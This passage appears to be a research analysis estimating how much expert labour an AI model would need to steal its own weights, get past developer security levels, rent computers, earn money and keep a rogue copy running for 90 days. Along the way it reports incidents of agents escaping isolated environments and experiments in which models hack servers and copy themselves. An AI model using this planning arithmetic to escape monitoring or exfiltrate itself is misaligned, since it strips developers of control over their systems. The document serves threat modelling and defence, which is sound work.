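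So the response took an hour, but detection may have taken up to three days. Nobody was stealing weights, and the traffic that raised the alert may have started later than the rest of the activity. At 100 megabits a second, a thief could copy about 3.2 terabytes in three days, which is more than the whole model. In one hour, the thief could copy only 45 gigabytes, a small part of the model that is unusable without the rest.

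A developer can use the same arithmetic to set its speed limit. For a 2-terabyte transfer to take more than an hour, the developer must keep the speed below about 4.4 gigabits a second. For it to take more than three days, the limit is about 62 megabits a second. A developer that detects a transfer sooner can therefore set a looser limit, which is useful if its engineers complain about slow connections. AISI has acknowledged that general monitoring caught its incident after the fact, and that real-time monitoring of the evaluation could have flagged or blocked the behaviour sooner. It is now adding real-time monitoring.

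If 2 terabytes can leave in 27 minutes at full speed, a security team that takes an hour to react would be too late, and only an automatic block would stop the transfer.

### The first two rows of the estimate

The figures in the table are estimates for the reference case at moderate security. The three values are the low, central and high figures.

| Step | Expert hours | Elapsed time | Can the AI try again after failing? |
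|---|---|---|---|
| Reach the weights | 8 / 40 / 200 | 1 day / 1 week / 5 weeks | Sometimes; some failures would raise an alarm |
| Move them out | 2 / 10 / 40 | 3 hours / 3 days / 6 months | Probably not |

The central estimate of 40 hours for reaching the weights is twice AISI's figure of 20 hours for "The Last Ones". The doubling is a judgement. Working quietly in a larger network with no planted route might take three or four times as long as AISI's figure, but starting with an engineer's permissions saves some of that time. The low estimate assumes the developer's engineers already have most of the access they would need, so the newcomer mainly has to learn how the company stores its models. The high estimate of five working weeks allows for original research of the kind Zero Energy required. Elapsed time assumes one person working eight hours a day, with no long wait for approval.

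The estimate of 10 hours for moving the weights out has weaker support, because nobody has published how long a person takes to do anything similar. It equals six or seven tasks of an hour and a half each, which seemed to be the typical length in RepliBench, and covers preparation, the transfer and checking the result. The central estimate of elapsed time assumes a transfer speed of 100 megabits a second. The high estimate adds about 30 hours of work to tend a transfer that runs at 1 megabit a second for half a year.

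Both rows assume that the step is possible. If a second person always refuses the request and the network has no other way to the weights, someone with 2,000 hours would be no more likely to succeed than someone with 40. An estimator who thinks there is a one-in-three chance of that should leave the hours unchanged and multiply the chance of success by two-thirds.

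## How the estimate changes with the developer's security level

The central estimate of 50 hours for getting the weights out assumes a developer with moderate security. A skilled person could steal a careless developer's weights with a day's work, while only a few governments might be able to steal weights guarded as closely as state secrets. RAND's security scale describes attackers by how many people they have and how long they work, so its levels can be converted to expert hours.

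### RAND's five kinds of attacker

*Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) lists 38 attack vectors, or ways to steal a model's weights, in nine categories. Four categories cover ordinary hacking, such as using stolen credentials or exploiting software flaws. The other five are attacks specific to AI, unusual access to data or networks, physical intrusion, attacks through suppliers, and human intelligence, which includes bribery and extortion. RAND kept a vector if it found a real case, if most of the experts who commented thought the vector likely to emerge, or if several experts vouched for nonpublic cases. It interviewed 32 experts, 14 of them senior staff at frontier AI companies.

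RAND then defined five operational capacities, OC1 to OC5, which grade attacks by the people, time, money and skill they involve. Each has a matching security level, so SL3 is the security a developer needs against an OC3 attack. Experts scored how feasible each attack vector is for each capacity, from 1 (low) to 5 (high). A protective measure belongs to the lowest security level whose matching attackers score above 1 on the vector it blocks. Eight of the 38 vectors are probably feasible only for OC4 or OC5, so a developer aiming only for SL3 can ignore them.

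Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, RAND's follow-up on protecting research secrets, reprint the definitions:

| Capacity | People | Time | Budget | What they start with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1, amateur attempts | A single individual with some limited professional expertise in information security | Several days | Up to $1,000 | No infrastructure or access |
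| OC2, professional opportunistic efforts | A single individual who is broadly capable in information security | Several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Personal cyber infrastructure, no access |
| OC3, cybercrime syndicates and insider threats | Ten experienced professionals in information security | Several months | Up to $1 million | Major cyberattack infrastructure, no access (insiders have fewer resources but significant access) |
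| OC4, standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | 100 individuals experienced in a variety of relevant professions | A year | Up to $10 million | Vast infrastructure and state resources |
| OC5, top-priority operations by the top cyber-capable institutions | 1,000 individuals with expertise years ahead of the public state of the art | Years | Up to $1 billion | State-level infrastructure and access developed over decades |

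### From people and months to expert hours

A working month is about 160 hours, so the labour in an operation, in hours, is the number of people times the number of months times 160. RAND's wording is imprecise, so in the table below "several" means four and "years" means three years. Four days is a fifth of a working month.

| Security level | Attack it should withstand | People × months × 160 | Total expert hours | Most hours any one person works |
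|---|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | OC1 | 1 × 0.2 × 160 | 32 | 32 |
| SL2 | OC2 | 1 × 1 × 160 | 160 | 160 |
| SL3 | OC3 | 10 × 4 × 160 | 6,400 | 640 |
| SL4 | OC4 | 100 × 12 × 160 | 192,000 | 1,920 |
| SL5 | OC5 | 1,000 × 36 × 160 | 5,760,000 | 5,760 |

The highest total is 180,000 times the lowest, a little over five orders of magnitude. This gap changes little if the vague words are read differently. If "several" can mean anything from three to seven and "years" anything from two to five, the gap is between 4.8 and 5.6 orders of magnitude. SL2 withstands only five times as much labour as SL1, while each later step multiplies the labour by 30 or 40. Whether a developer is at SL2 or SL3 therefore matters far more than whether it is at SL1 or SL2.

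RAND's budgets provide a rough check on the hours. If each budget has to cover wages, it works out to $31 an hour for OC1, $52 for OC4 and $174 for OC5. These are believable rates for skilled work, so the hours and budgets are at least consistent with operations of similar size.

The totals are still a poor guide to how much effort a theft takes. They show how much a security level should withstand, so defeating it takes more. A developer at SL2 should stop an attack of 160 hours but has no reason to expect to stop one of 6,400, and a successful attack would take somewhere between the two. The totals also leave out preparation. An OC5 team uses tools and access that its government has spent decades building, and RAND notes that for such attackers one more operation takes far fewer resources than the whole effort, including developing the capability. Someone starting from nothing would need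 more hours than the table gives.

### Why the totals overstate the critical path

A hundred people working for a year put in 192,000 hours, but none of them works more than about 1,920. A chain of tasks that must be done in order has to fit into the same year, so it can take at most 8,760 hours, even if teams work in shifts around the clock. This is why total labour rises by a factor of 36,000 from SL2 to SL5, while the most that one person works, shown in the last column of the table, rises by a factor of only 36.

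A large team probably spends much of its labour on alternative approaches. One group looks for unknown flaws in software, another studies the developer's suppliers, and a third tries to recruit an employee. Only one of these efforts has to succeed, and the failed ones add to the total labour without adding steps to the one that works. The team also spends some of the months waiting, for example for an employee to reply or a supplier to ship a part.

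For an AI that can run many copies, the hardest part of defeating SL4 could therefore be a chain of steps that takes several hundred hours, alongside a very large amount of work that the copies can share. The chain might be longer if the work is hard to divide. RAND's definitions don't specify how the hundred people divide the work, so 1,920 hours is only an upper limit on the chain's length.

### Does a scale for human attackers fit an AI?

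RAND put people, money, skill, infrastructure and access on a single scale, where each capacity includes everything the lower ones have. This is reasonable for human organisations, since any that can assign a thousand experts to one target can also pay for equipment, but AI agents have a much stranger mix of resources.

Headcount and budget are poor guides to how capable an AI attacker is. OpenAI has had 10,000 agents work together on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news article. That is ten times the headcount RAND gives the most capable states. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on AISI's hardened cyber range cost $168, well within an amateur's budget of $1,000, for work that would plausibly take a person weeks.

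Access is the AI's largest advantage. RAND puts a lone insider in the same attacker category, OC3, as ten professional hackers because robust defence against either takes a similar investment, even though the insider has far fewer resources and less expertise. The AI in the reference case also starts inside. Running as many copies reduces the elapsed time, but neither that nor familiarity with the developer's code changes how many hours a human newcomer would need.

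An AI also has handicaps that RAND's attackers don't. Of the 38 attack vectors, seven involve physical access, from planting a device to an armed break-in, and another five involve human intelligence. An AI without a body cannot enter a building, and it has little to offer as a bribe until it has money. It can write persuasive messages, as models did with some success in RepliBench, so it could still use some of the human intelligence vectors. With a willing accomplice, it could use most of the vectors in both groups.

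Losing these routes matters little at SL1 or SL2, where ordinary hacking is often enough. It could be decisive at SL4 and SL5, where the developer has put great effort into closing the digital routes, but a state could still send people if hacking failed.

The AI's other handicap is that it does its thinking on the developer's computers, where the developer can monitor that thinking in a way it can't with a foreign hacker. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026) described detectors that inspect a model's internal activity at every token and pass possible problems to automated investigators. The monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the inference being monitored. Extra copies can help the AI, but under such monitoring each one also gives the developer another chance to notice something, and one clear alarm might lead the developer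 to stop them all.

The advantages probably outweigh the handicaps at the lower security levels, where an engineer's permissions help a lot and the task doesn't require bribery. At the highest level, the handicaps could easily be greater.

### What the SL5 standard adds

RAND's 2024 report set out what SL5 has to withstand. In March 2026, the SL5 Task Force released a first draft of detailed requirements. The task force is a nonprofit that works with security staff from AI companies, data-centre operators and government specialists. Its draft, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), is a set of additions to NIST SP 800-53, a US government catalogue of security controls. It focuses on measures that take years to prepare, such as buildings and chips with the right security features.

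Under the draft, the network where a developer trains its models and uses them internally has no connection to any outside network. Within this network, the systems that read the weights directly are in "weight enclaves", each confined to a single facility. Only code that the developer has tested and signed can run there. A physical limit on outgoing bandwidth should keep the weights inside even if the other measures fail, and any larger transfer must be made on encrypted storage devices. Two people must authorise critical operations on protected models.

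AI models carry out research experiments in confined environments outside the enclaves. The agent in the reference case would therefore face a second barrier, and its engineer's permissions would help it much less than they do at a typical company today.

Thiergart and colleagues list models that try to exfiltrate themselves as a distinct form of insider threat. They include no measures specifically for such models in version 0.1, arguing that defences against states overlap substantially with those a developer would need against its own AI. The argument is convincing for bandwidth limits, which work the same way whoever is sending the data. It is weaker for personnel security, where the draft relies on background checks, employee interviews and reference checks. A developer would need some other basis for deciding how much to trust a model.

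The standard would also burden developers. Its bandwidth limit may make it infeasible to train one model across several sites, and Thiergart and colleagues leave open whether a private company can vet its staff well enough without government help. The task force wants developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to activate it within six months of deciding to.

### A range for each level

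RAND groups a lone insider with OC3's ten professionals, which gives a rough idea of how much work inside access saves. If the insider works for the same four months as the professionals, they put in 640 hours against the team's 6,400, so access reduces the work by a factor of 10. If the insider needs only one month, the factor is 40, and a middle value is 20. The comparison is loose because RAND grouped the two by the cost of defending against them, not by their chance of success. RAND's example of an insider is also a senior member of the research team, who probably has more access than an ordinary engineer.

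Defeating SL2 should take an outsider between 160 and 6,400 hours. The geometric mean is about 1,000 hours, and dividing by 20 gives 50, the same as the earlier estimate, which came mainly from AISI's cyber ranges. The exact match is luck, since either method could be wrong by a factor of several, but it is mildly reassuring that two methods with no data in common roughly agree.

The same calculation gives estimates for the other levels. The figures cover both of the first two steps, in expert hours:

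| Security level | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | 3 | 8 | 32 |
| SL2 | 10 | 50 | 240 |
| SL3 | 160 | 1,800 | 19,000 |
| SL4 | 5,000 | 50,000 | 600,000 |
| SL5 | 140,000 | 6 million | No upper limit |

For SL3 and SL4, the low figure divides the labour the level should withstand by 40, and the high figure divides the next level's labour by 10. SL2 keeps the narrower range of the earlier estimate, which is based on more direct evidence. For SL1, the calculation gives a central figure of about 4 hours, but the table uses 8 because finding 2 terabytes of files, moving them and checking the copy would take most of a working day even with no obstacles. The high figure for SL1 is RAND's 32 hours with no reduction for access.

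The central figure for SL5 also uses RAND's full total, because the enclaves remove most of the value of an engineer's permissions. There is no sixth capacity from which to calculate an upper limit.

The last two rows are much less reliable than the first three, because RAND's experts agreed far less about the abilities of OC4 and OC5 than about those of OC1 to OC3. RAND also warns that its assessments may underestimate the threat, since capable attackers have methods that outside experts don't know about. The assessments could just as easily overestimate the threat from an AI, because every remaining route into an SL5 enclave might require being physically present or bribing someone.

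### Where developers stand now

No developer publishes an independent measurement of its security level, so the available judgements are stated targets, expert impressions and inferences from incidents.

Anthropic's target is the most specific. Its ASL-3 standard of May 2025, as quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), covers criminals, corporate spies, terrorist groups and state programmes that use broad, untargeted techniques. That list is close to RAND's OC3, except that OC3 includes people like the "sophisticated" insiders whom the standard excludes. The target is therefore roughly SL3 against outsiders and lower against insiders. The December 2025 evaluation also criticises the standard for describing only vaguely the resources that Anthropic should devote to containment and for setting no quantitative threshold.

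Brass-Gershovich and colleagues wrote in 2026 that most frontier developers might already have measures like those at the lower levels. They thought that developers could probably begin on the third level immediately, and that the fourth and fifth might need government support. They were writing about protecting research secrets, which RAND rates on a parallel scale with the same five attackers, so their remarks are only indirect evidence about the security of model weights. In March 2026, a task force was aiming for the top level in 2028 or 2029, so it presumably knew of no developer that had already reached it.

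In July 2026, OpenAI's models got out of an isolated test environment and into Hugging Face's systems. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026) reports OpenAI's conclusion that isolated environments alone could not contain highly capable models. Getting onto the internet is different from reading the weights, so the incident doesn't establish OpenAI's security level. But it does suggest that a developer can be well defended against outsiders and still lose control of an agent that starts inside its systems.

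As of December 2026, the leading developers are probably between SL2 and SL3 against outsiders, and closer to SL2 against an agent they have given an engineer's permissions. The reference case therefore assumes SL2 by default. Smaller companies with frontier-level models could well be lower.

### OpenAI's new containment measures

OpenAI has since changed its research environment in ways that show which parts of an estimate a developer can shift within a few months. It began in August by requiring stronger isolation for programs that models write, reducing standing privileges, and expanding its monitoring. At that time, it aimed to raise an alert within 30 minutes of its monitoring system detecting a problem. If a model appeared to have crossed a critical security boundary, staff had another 30 minutes to establish that the alert was false. If they couldn't, they were expected to pause the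 work.

An incident in September showed that the response could take longer. On the 20th, an agent in training got limited internet access, and OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop it (Stan, 2026). The monitoring system detected the incident within 15 minutes and a person began investigating three minutes later, according to 日本時事新聞, so nearly all of the delay came after the investigation began. OpenAI then paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October. On 28 September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run.

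The November measures address the delay. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that halts a research model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to stop it. Output also halts if the system itself goes down. On 18 November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* explained how this system fits into a wider scheme with three stages: research, use by staff, and public release. A model must pass a safety review before it moves to the next stage.

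In the research stage, OpenAI now trains its frontier models without an internet connection, behind three layers of isolation. Teams of its strongest models continually test those layers. The company monitors all frontier inference, and if a model reaches the internet, an automatic system stops the job and calls the security team.

In 35 seconds, a connection of 10 gigabits a second could carry about 44 gigabytes, or 2% of the reference model. But the 35 seconds start only when a person or program decides to act. With September's 15 minutes for detection and three more before a person looked, about 1.4 of the 2 terabytes could have left before the model stopped, even if the reviewer had decided instantly. The automatic stop removes the wait for a human decision, but only in the case it covers. Stopping a model's output also does not necessarily stop a file transfer, so a developer that can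 stop its model quickly still needs limits on outgoing data.

All of this helps much less in the reference case, where the model already works as a coding agent for the staff. In OpenAI's scheme that is the second stage, when the model is outside the sandbox and has access to the internet and the company's Slack messages, source code and internal infrastructure. 日本時事新聞 reports that OpenAI calls this move a large change in risk. From then on, OpenAI relies mainly on alignment tests, classifiers and monitoring, especially for data leaving the company. Staff who use OpenAI's coding tool must by default run an automatic reviewer that assesses risky actions and refers them back to the user.

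A single company can thus have two quite different levels of protection against the same model. An agent that starts in the research stage has to break out of three layers of isolation before it can begin the six steps, which could add many hours. For an agent at the second stage, smaller standing privileges might add some hours to the first step, but the November measures mainly affect reliability, because a mistake is more likely to trigger an alarm and an alarm is more likely to end the attempt.

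### Which steps dominate the total

A developer's security has almost no effect on the last four steps. A cloud company that asks for identification does so however well the developer protected its network, and a fault in a rented machine takes the same time to repair. The illustrative hours for these steps came to 150. Adding them to the central figures for the first two steps gives:

| Security level | First two steps | Last four steps | Total hours | Share of the last four |
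|---|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | 8 | 150 | 158 | 95% |
| SL2 | 50 | 150 | 200 | 75% |
| SL3 | 1,800 | 150 | 1,950 | 8% |
| SL4 | 50,000 | 150 | 50,150 | 0.3% |
| SL5 | 6 million | 150 | 6 million | Under 0.01% |

The 150 hours are only a placeholder, but the pattern would hold if the true figure were anywhere from 50 to 450 hours. The last four steps would still make up at least 86% of the total at SL1 and at most 20% at SL3. At SL2, their share could be anywhere from 50% to 90%.

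Going from SL1 to SL2 increases the total labour of an escape by about a quarter, while going from SL2 to SL3 multiplies it by almost ten. A developer at SL1 that wants to know whether its model could escape should therefore focus mainly on whether the model can earn money and stay hidden. At SL3, nearly all the labour is in the theft.

Security does affect the last step, because it changes how soon the developer starts searching for the stolen copy. A developer with good monitoring may discover the theft the same day, while a less watchful one would take weeks. The search lowers the copy's chance of lasting 90 days and adds to the hours of upkeep, but the first effect is probably larger.

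After a leak, about 150 hours of labour remain, whether the developer was at SL1 or SL4. RAND counts at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly.

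## Obtaining money and computers and getting a copy running

The work is more ordinary outside the developer's network. Many people earn money online, rent computers and install software on them, usually without a security team watching. These steps are hard for an escaped copy mainly because a large model is expensive to run, so an estimate should start with the cost of renting computers.

### What one copy costs

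The reference model's 2 terabytes of weights would fill 25 H100s. A running model also needs memory for the text it is working on, and data centres usually rent out these chips in machines of eight. A realistic order is therefore four machines with 32 chips in total, which leaves 560 gigabytes for everything else. Running all 32 chips for 90 days takes 69,120 chip-hours.

In mid-October 2026, an index of actual H100 rentals stood at $2.74 per chip-hour and the median advertised price was $3.53, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). At those prices, 90 days cost $189,000 or $244,000. Newer chips cost more per hour but hold more. For late November, EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) gives $9.52 for Nvidia's B200 and $10.85 for the B300. At the cheap end are workstation cards, whose prices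 come from overfeed.news' *GPU rental prices*, a daily tracker. The table assumes whole machines of eight chips:

| Chip | Memory per chip | Chips needed | Price per chip-hour | Cost of 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTX PRO 6000 (workstation card) | 96 GB | 24 | $1.38 | $71,000 |
| H100 | 80 GB | 32 | $2.74 | $189,000 |
| B200 | 192 GB | 16 | $9.52 | $329,000 |
| B300 | 288 GB | 8 | $10.85 | $187,000 |

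The workstation cards have slower memory and links, so a copy spread over 24 of them would run much more slowly. A single B300 machine costs about the same as four H100 machines and is simpler to manage, because the whole model fits inside it. A reasonable central estimate of the cost is $190,000, or about $2,100 a day. Storing each weight in one byte instead of two would roughly halve the cost, probably with some loss of quality.

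For this price, one copy could run perhaps dozens of agents at once if it had enough work for them, because a single pass over the weights can serve many conversations.

### The rent in hours of freelance work

An estimator needs a wage to convert the rent into working hours. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) collected 240 projects, including product designs, architectural drawings, animations and data analysis, that professionals had already completed, mostly through freelance platforms. The average project took 28.9 hours and cost $632.60, or about $22 an hour.

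Earning $190,000 at that wage, before any platform fees or taxes, would take about 8,600 hours, or 300 average projects. That is full-time work for about 17 people over the 90 days. The freelancers whom Mazeika and colleagues recruited had completed 89 jobs each on average over their whole time on the platform, so 300 in three months would be very unusual for one account.

The assumed wage could be several times too high or too low. Those same freelancers earned an average of $23,364 over 2,341 hours, or about $10 an hour, and at that rate the total would rise to 19,000 hours. A specialist who charged $100 an hour would need 1,900 hours.

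The rent isn't all due at once, but in the reference case the money for the first payment has to arrive before the transfer, while the model is still running only inside the developer. One week's rent is about $15,000, which is the pay for 23 average projects, or about 670 hours' worth of work. Doing that much outside work on the developer's computers would create a lot of activity that the developer's monitoring could detect.

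### How much of this work AI can do

The Remote Labor Index also measures the automation rate, which is the share of these projects that AI agents complete to a professional standard. An agent gets the client's brief and input files and produces the finished work. Three human evaluators then compare it with the professional's work and decide by majority whether a reasonable client would accept it.

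In October 2025 the best agent, Manus, had a rate of 2.5%. Many failures were basic. About 18% of the AI deliverables included corrupted files, and 36% were incomplete, such as an 8-second video when the client wanted 8 minutes.

The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that Claude Fable 5 had reached 15.8% by July 2026. The test conditions had also improved, so the comparison isn't purely between models. Agents could work for up to 24 hours on a desktop with more than 30 professional applications, and a second agent criticised each deliverable until it accepted the work or the budget ran out.

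The latest result is 41.3%, for Claude Fable 5.2, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*. The same table lists 17.9% for Fable 5.1, 21.3% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 20.8% for GPT-6 Astra. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) dates the release to 9 November, so the best score rose more than sixteenfold in just over a year.

The automation rate can be turned into a number of attempts. If a copy needs 300 accepted projects and each accepted project pays the average price, the requirement falls like this:

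| Date | Best automation rate | Projects to attempt for 300 acceptances |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | 2.5% | 12,000 |
| July 2026 | 15.8% | 1,900 |
| November 2026 | 41.3% | 730 |

The last figure is probably too low for this mix of work, because AI agents have tended to succeed on the cheaper projects. In the 2025 results, Manus completed 2.5% of the projects but would have earned 1.2% of the money. If the same ratio held at a completion rate of 41.3%, the copy would have to attempt about 1,500 projects.

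The copy's rented chips could probably handle the work. The Center for AI Safety allowed Fable 5 up to $150 of inference per project, so 730 attempts would cost at most $110,000 at retail prices, well below the rent. Making 1,500 attempts would cost up to $225,000, closer to the limit of what the chips could do.

Clients could be a tighter constraint. At a success rate of 41.3%, more than 400 of the 730 would receive work that a reasonable client would reject. Some failures would also look dishonest, and a few complaints about those could get an account closed. For example, when GPT-5.5 had to redesign a bathroom, it delivered an attractive picture from an image generator alongside a malformed 3D model.

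The index also leaves out jobs that involve dealing with a client, so it doesn't test finding work, agreeing on a price or settling a dispute. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, argue that AI that improves on the index should also become more useful in practice, but that the index's tasks are too self-contained for a high score to show that AI can do a whole job unaided. But a copy that took only suitable projects might have a much higher success rate than 41.3%, because the index gives a lot of weight to design and video and excludes back-end software development, which agents are probably better at.

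Human hours are a poor guide to whether an AI can do a particular project. When the Center for AI Safety grouped the projects by how long professionals had taken, the models' success rates stayed flat or rose slightly as the projects got longer. Current models can finish some coding jobs in minutes that take a person hours, but they can't transcribe music well, which a skilled person does quickly. The estimate for obtaining money can therefore measure the labour involved, but a time horizon from software tasks is weak evidence of whether an AI would succeed.

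### Crime, and who will sell to an escaped AI

Honest freelancing is probably one of the slower ways to raise $190,000. In a November 2024 analysis of rogue replication, METR considered cybercrime as a source of income for a much larger operation, with thousands of copies or more. METR reasoned that agents that were good at cybercrime and much cheaper than human labour would probably earn enough to buy a great deal of computing power. For example, a 5% share of one established kind of online fraud would bring in hundreds of millions of dollars a year. Even $200 million would pay to run about 260 copies of the reference model continuously for a year.

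An AI would find it harder to buy or rent chips because it is not a legal person. METR considered this a real obstacle but not a decisive one, since sellers' identity checks varied and ordinary shops sold consumer chips that could run models. Overall, it found no decisive barrier to large-scale rogue replication.

Critics of this view accept that the crimes would be hard to stop but think it would be relatively easy to stop the criminals from paying for computers. A large model needs expensive equipment, and sellers could check who their customers are. A larger population of agents needs more machines and is easier to notice. If governments were worried enough to slow down AI development, they could presumably also cut off rogue buyers.

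Defenders reply that sellers would have to control a very large number of ordinary machines. Even a model several times larger than the reference model can be spread over standard eight-chip machines. Each machine passes only about 32 kilobytes to the next for each fragment of text. An ordinary data-centre link of 1 gigabyte a second could carry about 30,000 such transfers a second, so the buyer doesn't need a purpose-built supercomputer. Existing chips are scattered around the world, and some countries would probably keep looser rules than others.

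The defenders concede that a determined worldwide effort could keep rogue AIs from getting most of the chip supply, and that the AIs' position would worsen as sellers handled newer chips more carefully. They doubt only that it could keep the AIs from getting any chips at all, which matters more for the reference case. One copy needs between 8 and 32 data-centre chips for three months, and an order of that size probably wouldn't attract attention by itself. The critics' argument is much stronger against a population that doubles every month.

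Even if there is no decisive barrier to rogue replication, a particular AI may not be capable of it. When METR evaluated GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in late 2025, it judged that agents developed over the following six months were unlikely to be able to acquire, maintain and defend the resources they would need, unless progress suddenly sped up. Such agents would have to perform complex operations reliably while fraud teams and police tried to catch them. METR also noted that agents that could solve hour-long programming problems had made catastrophic errors when stocking a vending machine or organising a simple party.

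That forecast only covered the period up to spring 2026. It relied partly on a projection that 50% time horizons would stay below 20 hours, which recent models have exceeded. The gap between how models perform on tests and on messier real-world work has probably narrowed, judging by Remote Labor Index scores, but nobody has shown that it has closed.

### Experiments in which models copy themselves

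An AI could also get computers without money or a willing seller by breaking into them. Air, Volkov and colleagues at Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies dangerous AI capabilities, tested this in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026). They set up two isolated environments that behaved like separate computers. One held the agent's tools and model files, and the other ran a web application with a planted weakness. The agent had to break into the second computer, copy the model and its scaffolding there, and start the model. A run succeeded if the new copy answered requests.

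Claude and GPT models run on their developers' servers, so they couldn't copy their own weights. They copied Qwen3.5-122B-A10B instead, an open model of about 119 gigabytes. Claude's success rate rose from 6% with Opus 4, released in May 2025, to 16% with Opus 4.5 and 81% with Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. These rates exclude runs in which the model refused the task. The numbers of runs that reached each stage show where the improvement came from:

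| Stage reached | Opus 4 | Opus 4.5 | Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Started the task | 36 | 37 | 36 |
| Full control of the second computer | 36 | 37 | 35 |
| Weights copied | 8 | 32 | 35 |
| Model software started | 4 | 26 | 34 |
| Copy answered requests | 2 | 6 | 29 |

Opus 4, the oldest of the three models, took control of the target every time, so none of the improvement came from breaking in. Opus 4 usually failed to move the files, and Opus 4.5 moved them but usually couldn't get the copied model to answer. The rise to 81% is therefore mostly evidence about getting a copy running. With only 36 runs, the true rate for Opus 4.6 could easily be anywhere from 65% to 90%, but the difference from Opus 4 is far too large to be due to chance.

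OpenAI's models improved later, from no successes with GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 to success in 33% of runs with GPT-5.4. Open models can copy their own weights, and the best of them, Qwen3.6-27B, also succeeded in 33% of runs, although it is small enough to run on a single data-centre chip.

Air and colleagues also tested whether a copy could make another copy. They rented four computers in Canada, the United States, Finland and India, and started Qwen3.6-27B on the first with a single instruction. It broke into the second computer and installed itself there. That copy did the same to the third computer, and the next copy to the fourth. Each break-in used a different planted weakness. The three copies took 2 hours and 41 minutes, or about 54 minutes each, without human help.

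The chain shows that copying can continue, but not that it is reliable. In a separate series with Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, the success rate was 19% for the first copy, 9% for the second and 6% for the third, with each stage starting from a working copy. If the stages are independent, an agent with one try at each would complete all three about once in a thousand runs. An agent that could retry would do much better.

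### Earlier copying experiments

Earlier work had tested the parts separately. Air and colleagues report that Pan and colleagues (2025) gave an agent built on Qwen2.5-32B direct access to the second computer, and that it copied itself in 70% of attempts. RepliBench scored many of the component skills but did not combine them in one run. The Palisade study also required the agent to break into the second computer, and each copy then had to make the next one.

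*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026), from Shanghai AI Laboratory, tested how AI agents choose where to copy themselves. The agents ran as a service on a managed cluster, a group of computers whose software can start and stop programs automatically. They had to keep their service available while another process repeatedly shut down instances of it. Starting more instances in the same place helped only briefly, because the process shut those down too. To succeed, an agent had to set up a separate deployment.

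Of the 21 model configurations, 14 never fully succeeded, and the highest success rate was 70%. Many of those 14 copied themselves readily. Qwen2.5-72B, for example, started new instances in 80% of runs, but always in the deployment that was shrinking. The models date from 2024 and 2025, so the scores are out of date, but they still show that making a copy is a different skill from making one that lasts, even when the cluster does most of the installation.

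### How far the experiments are from the reference case

In the Palisade study, each target had a single, easily exploited weakness and nothing to detect or block an intruder. The agents were told which computer to attack, and it already had suitable chips and enough disk space. Air and colleagues think that finding such computers on the real internet is probably the main bottleneck, since few servers that an attacker can reach have the right chips.

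This problem is worse for the 2-terabyte reference model. A small Qwen model needs one chip, and many organisations have a machine with at least one. The reference model needs a whole machine of the newest kind or several older ones linked together. Somebody is probably already using such machines for expensive work and would notice if they slowed down. Hacking is therefore a less promising way to get computers for the reference model than one might infer from the 81%.

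A larger model is also harder to install. The files are about 17 times the size of those in the Palisade runs. Open models come with public software that runs them on common chips, but a developer's private model may depend on the developer's own inference software. In that case, the agent would have to copy that software as well as the weights, or rebuild the relevant parts, and then get it to work on machines that may differ from the developer's. An agent with an engineer's permissions can read the company's code, so it could probably prepare for this.

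### From a first answer to 90 days of service

The Palisade runs ended when the copy answered requests, but the reference copy has to keep working for three months. In its late 2025 evaluation, METR estimated that an expert software engineer would take more than 20 hours to set up a language model service that is robust to hardware failures. That is at least 20 times as long as the average link in the Palisade chain took, although the Palisade average is an AI's running time.

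If the model is spread over four machines and each fails once every six months on average, the four would have about two failures in total over 90 days. Each failure would stop the whole model, because the other three machines hold only parts of it.

When such a failure hits an ordinary online service, an engineer gets an alert and restarts the machine. If an escaped model has only one copy running, the failure stops the model itself, so nobody is left to restart the machine. The model therefore needs a recovery system that works without it, or a second copy, which would double the rent. This makes the 20 hours hard to avoid in the reference case, though a copy that only had to run for one day could accept the risk of a failure.

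Recovery also takes skills that a test of installation doesn't measure. The person building the service has to anticipate failures and test the recovery system by deliberately breaking things. A mistake may stay hidden for weeks. But the builder can practise on the rented machines, and a failed rehearsal usually costs only some rent.

### Steps three to five of the estimate

The figures below are again estimates, with low, central and high values:

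| Step | Expert hours | Elapsed time | Can the AI try again after failing? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obtain money | 15 / 60 / 300, plus about 8,600 of routine work if freelancing pays the rent | 3 days / 3 weeks / 4 months | Usually |
| Obtain computers | 2 / 10 / 60 | 1 day / 1 week / 2 months | Usually |
| Get the copy running | 8 / 40 / 150 | 1 day / 1 week / 1 month | Yes |

The 60-hour estimate for obtaining money covers an average freelance project of about 29 hours, plus roughly the same amount of time for opening accounts, finding clients and getting paid. The low estimate assumes a willing backer or a single large payment makes most of this work unnecessary. The high estimate allows for four failed schemes before one works. Waiting for payment accounts for much of the elapsed time.

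Nobody has published timings for obtaining computers on this scale, so the figure of 10 hours is a judgement. It covers comparing sellers, opening accounts, completing the sellers' checks and testing the machines. Dealing with refusals could take far longer. As with access to the weights, the possibility that every seller refuses should be counted in the chance of success.

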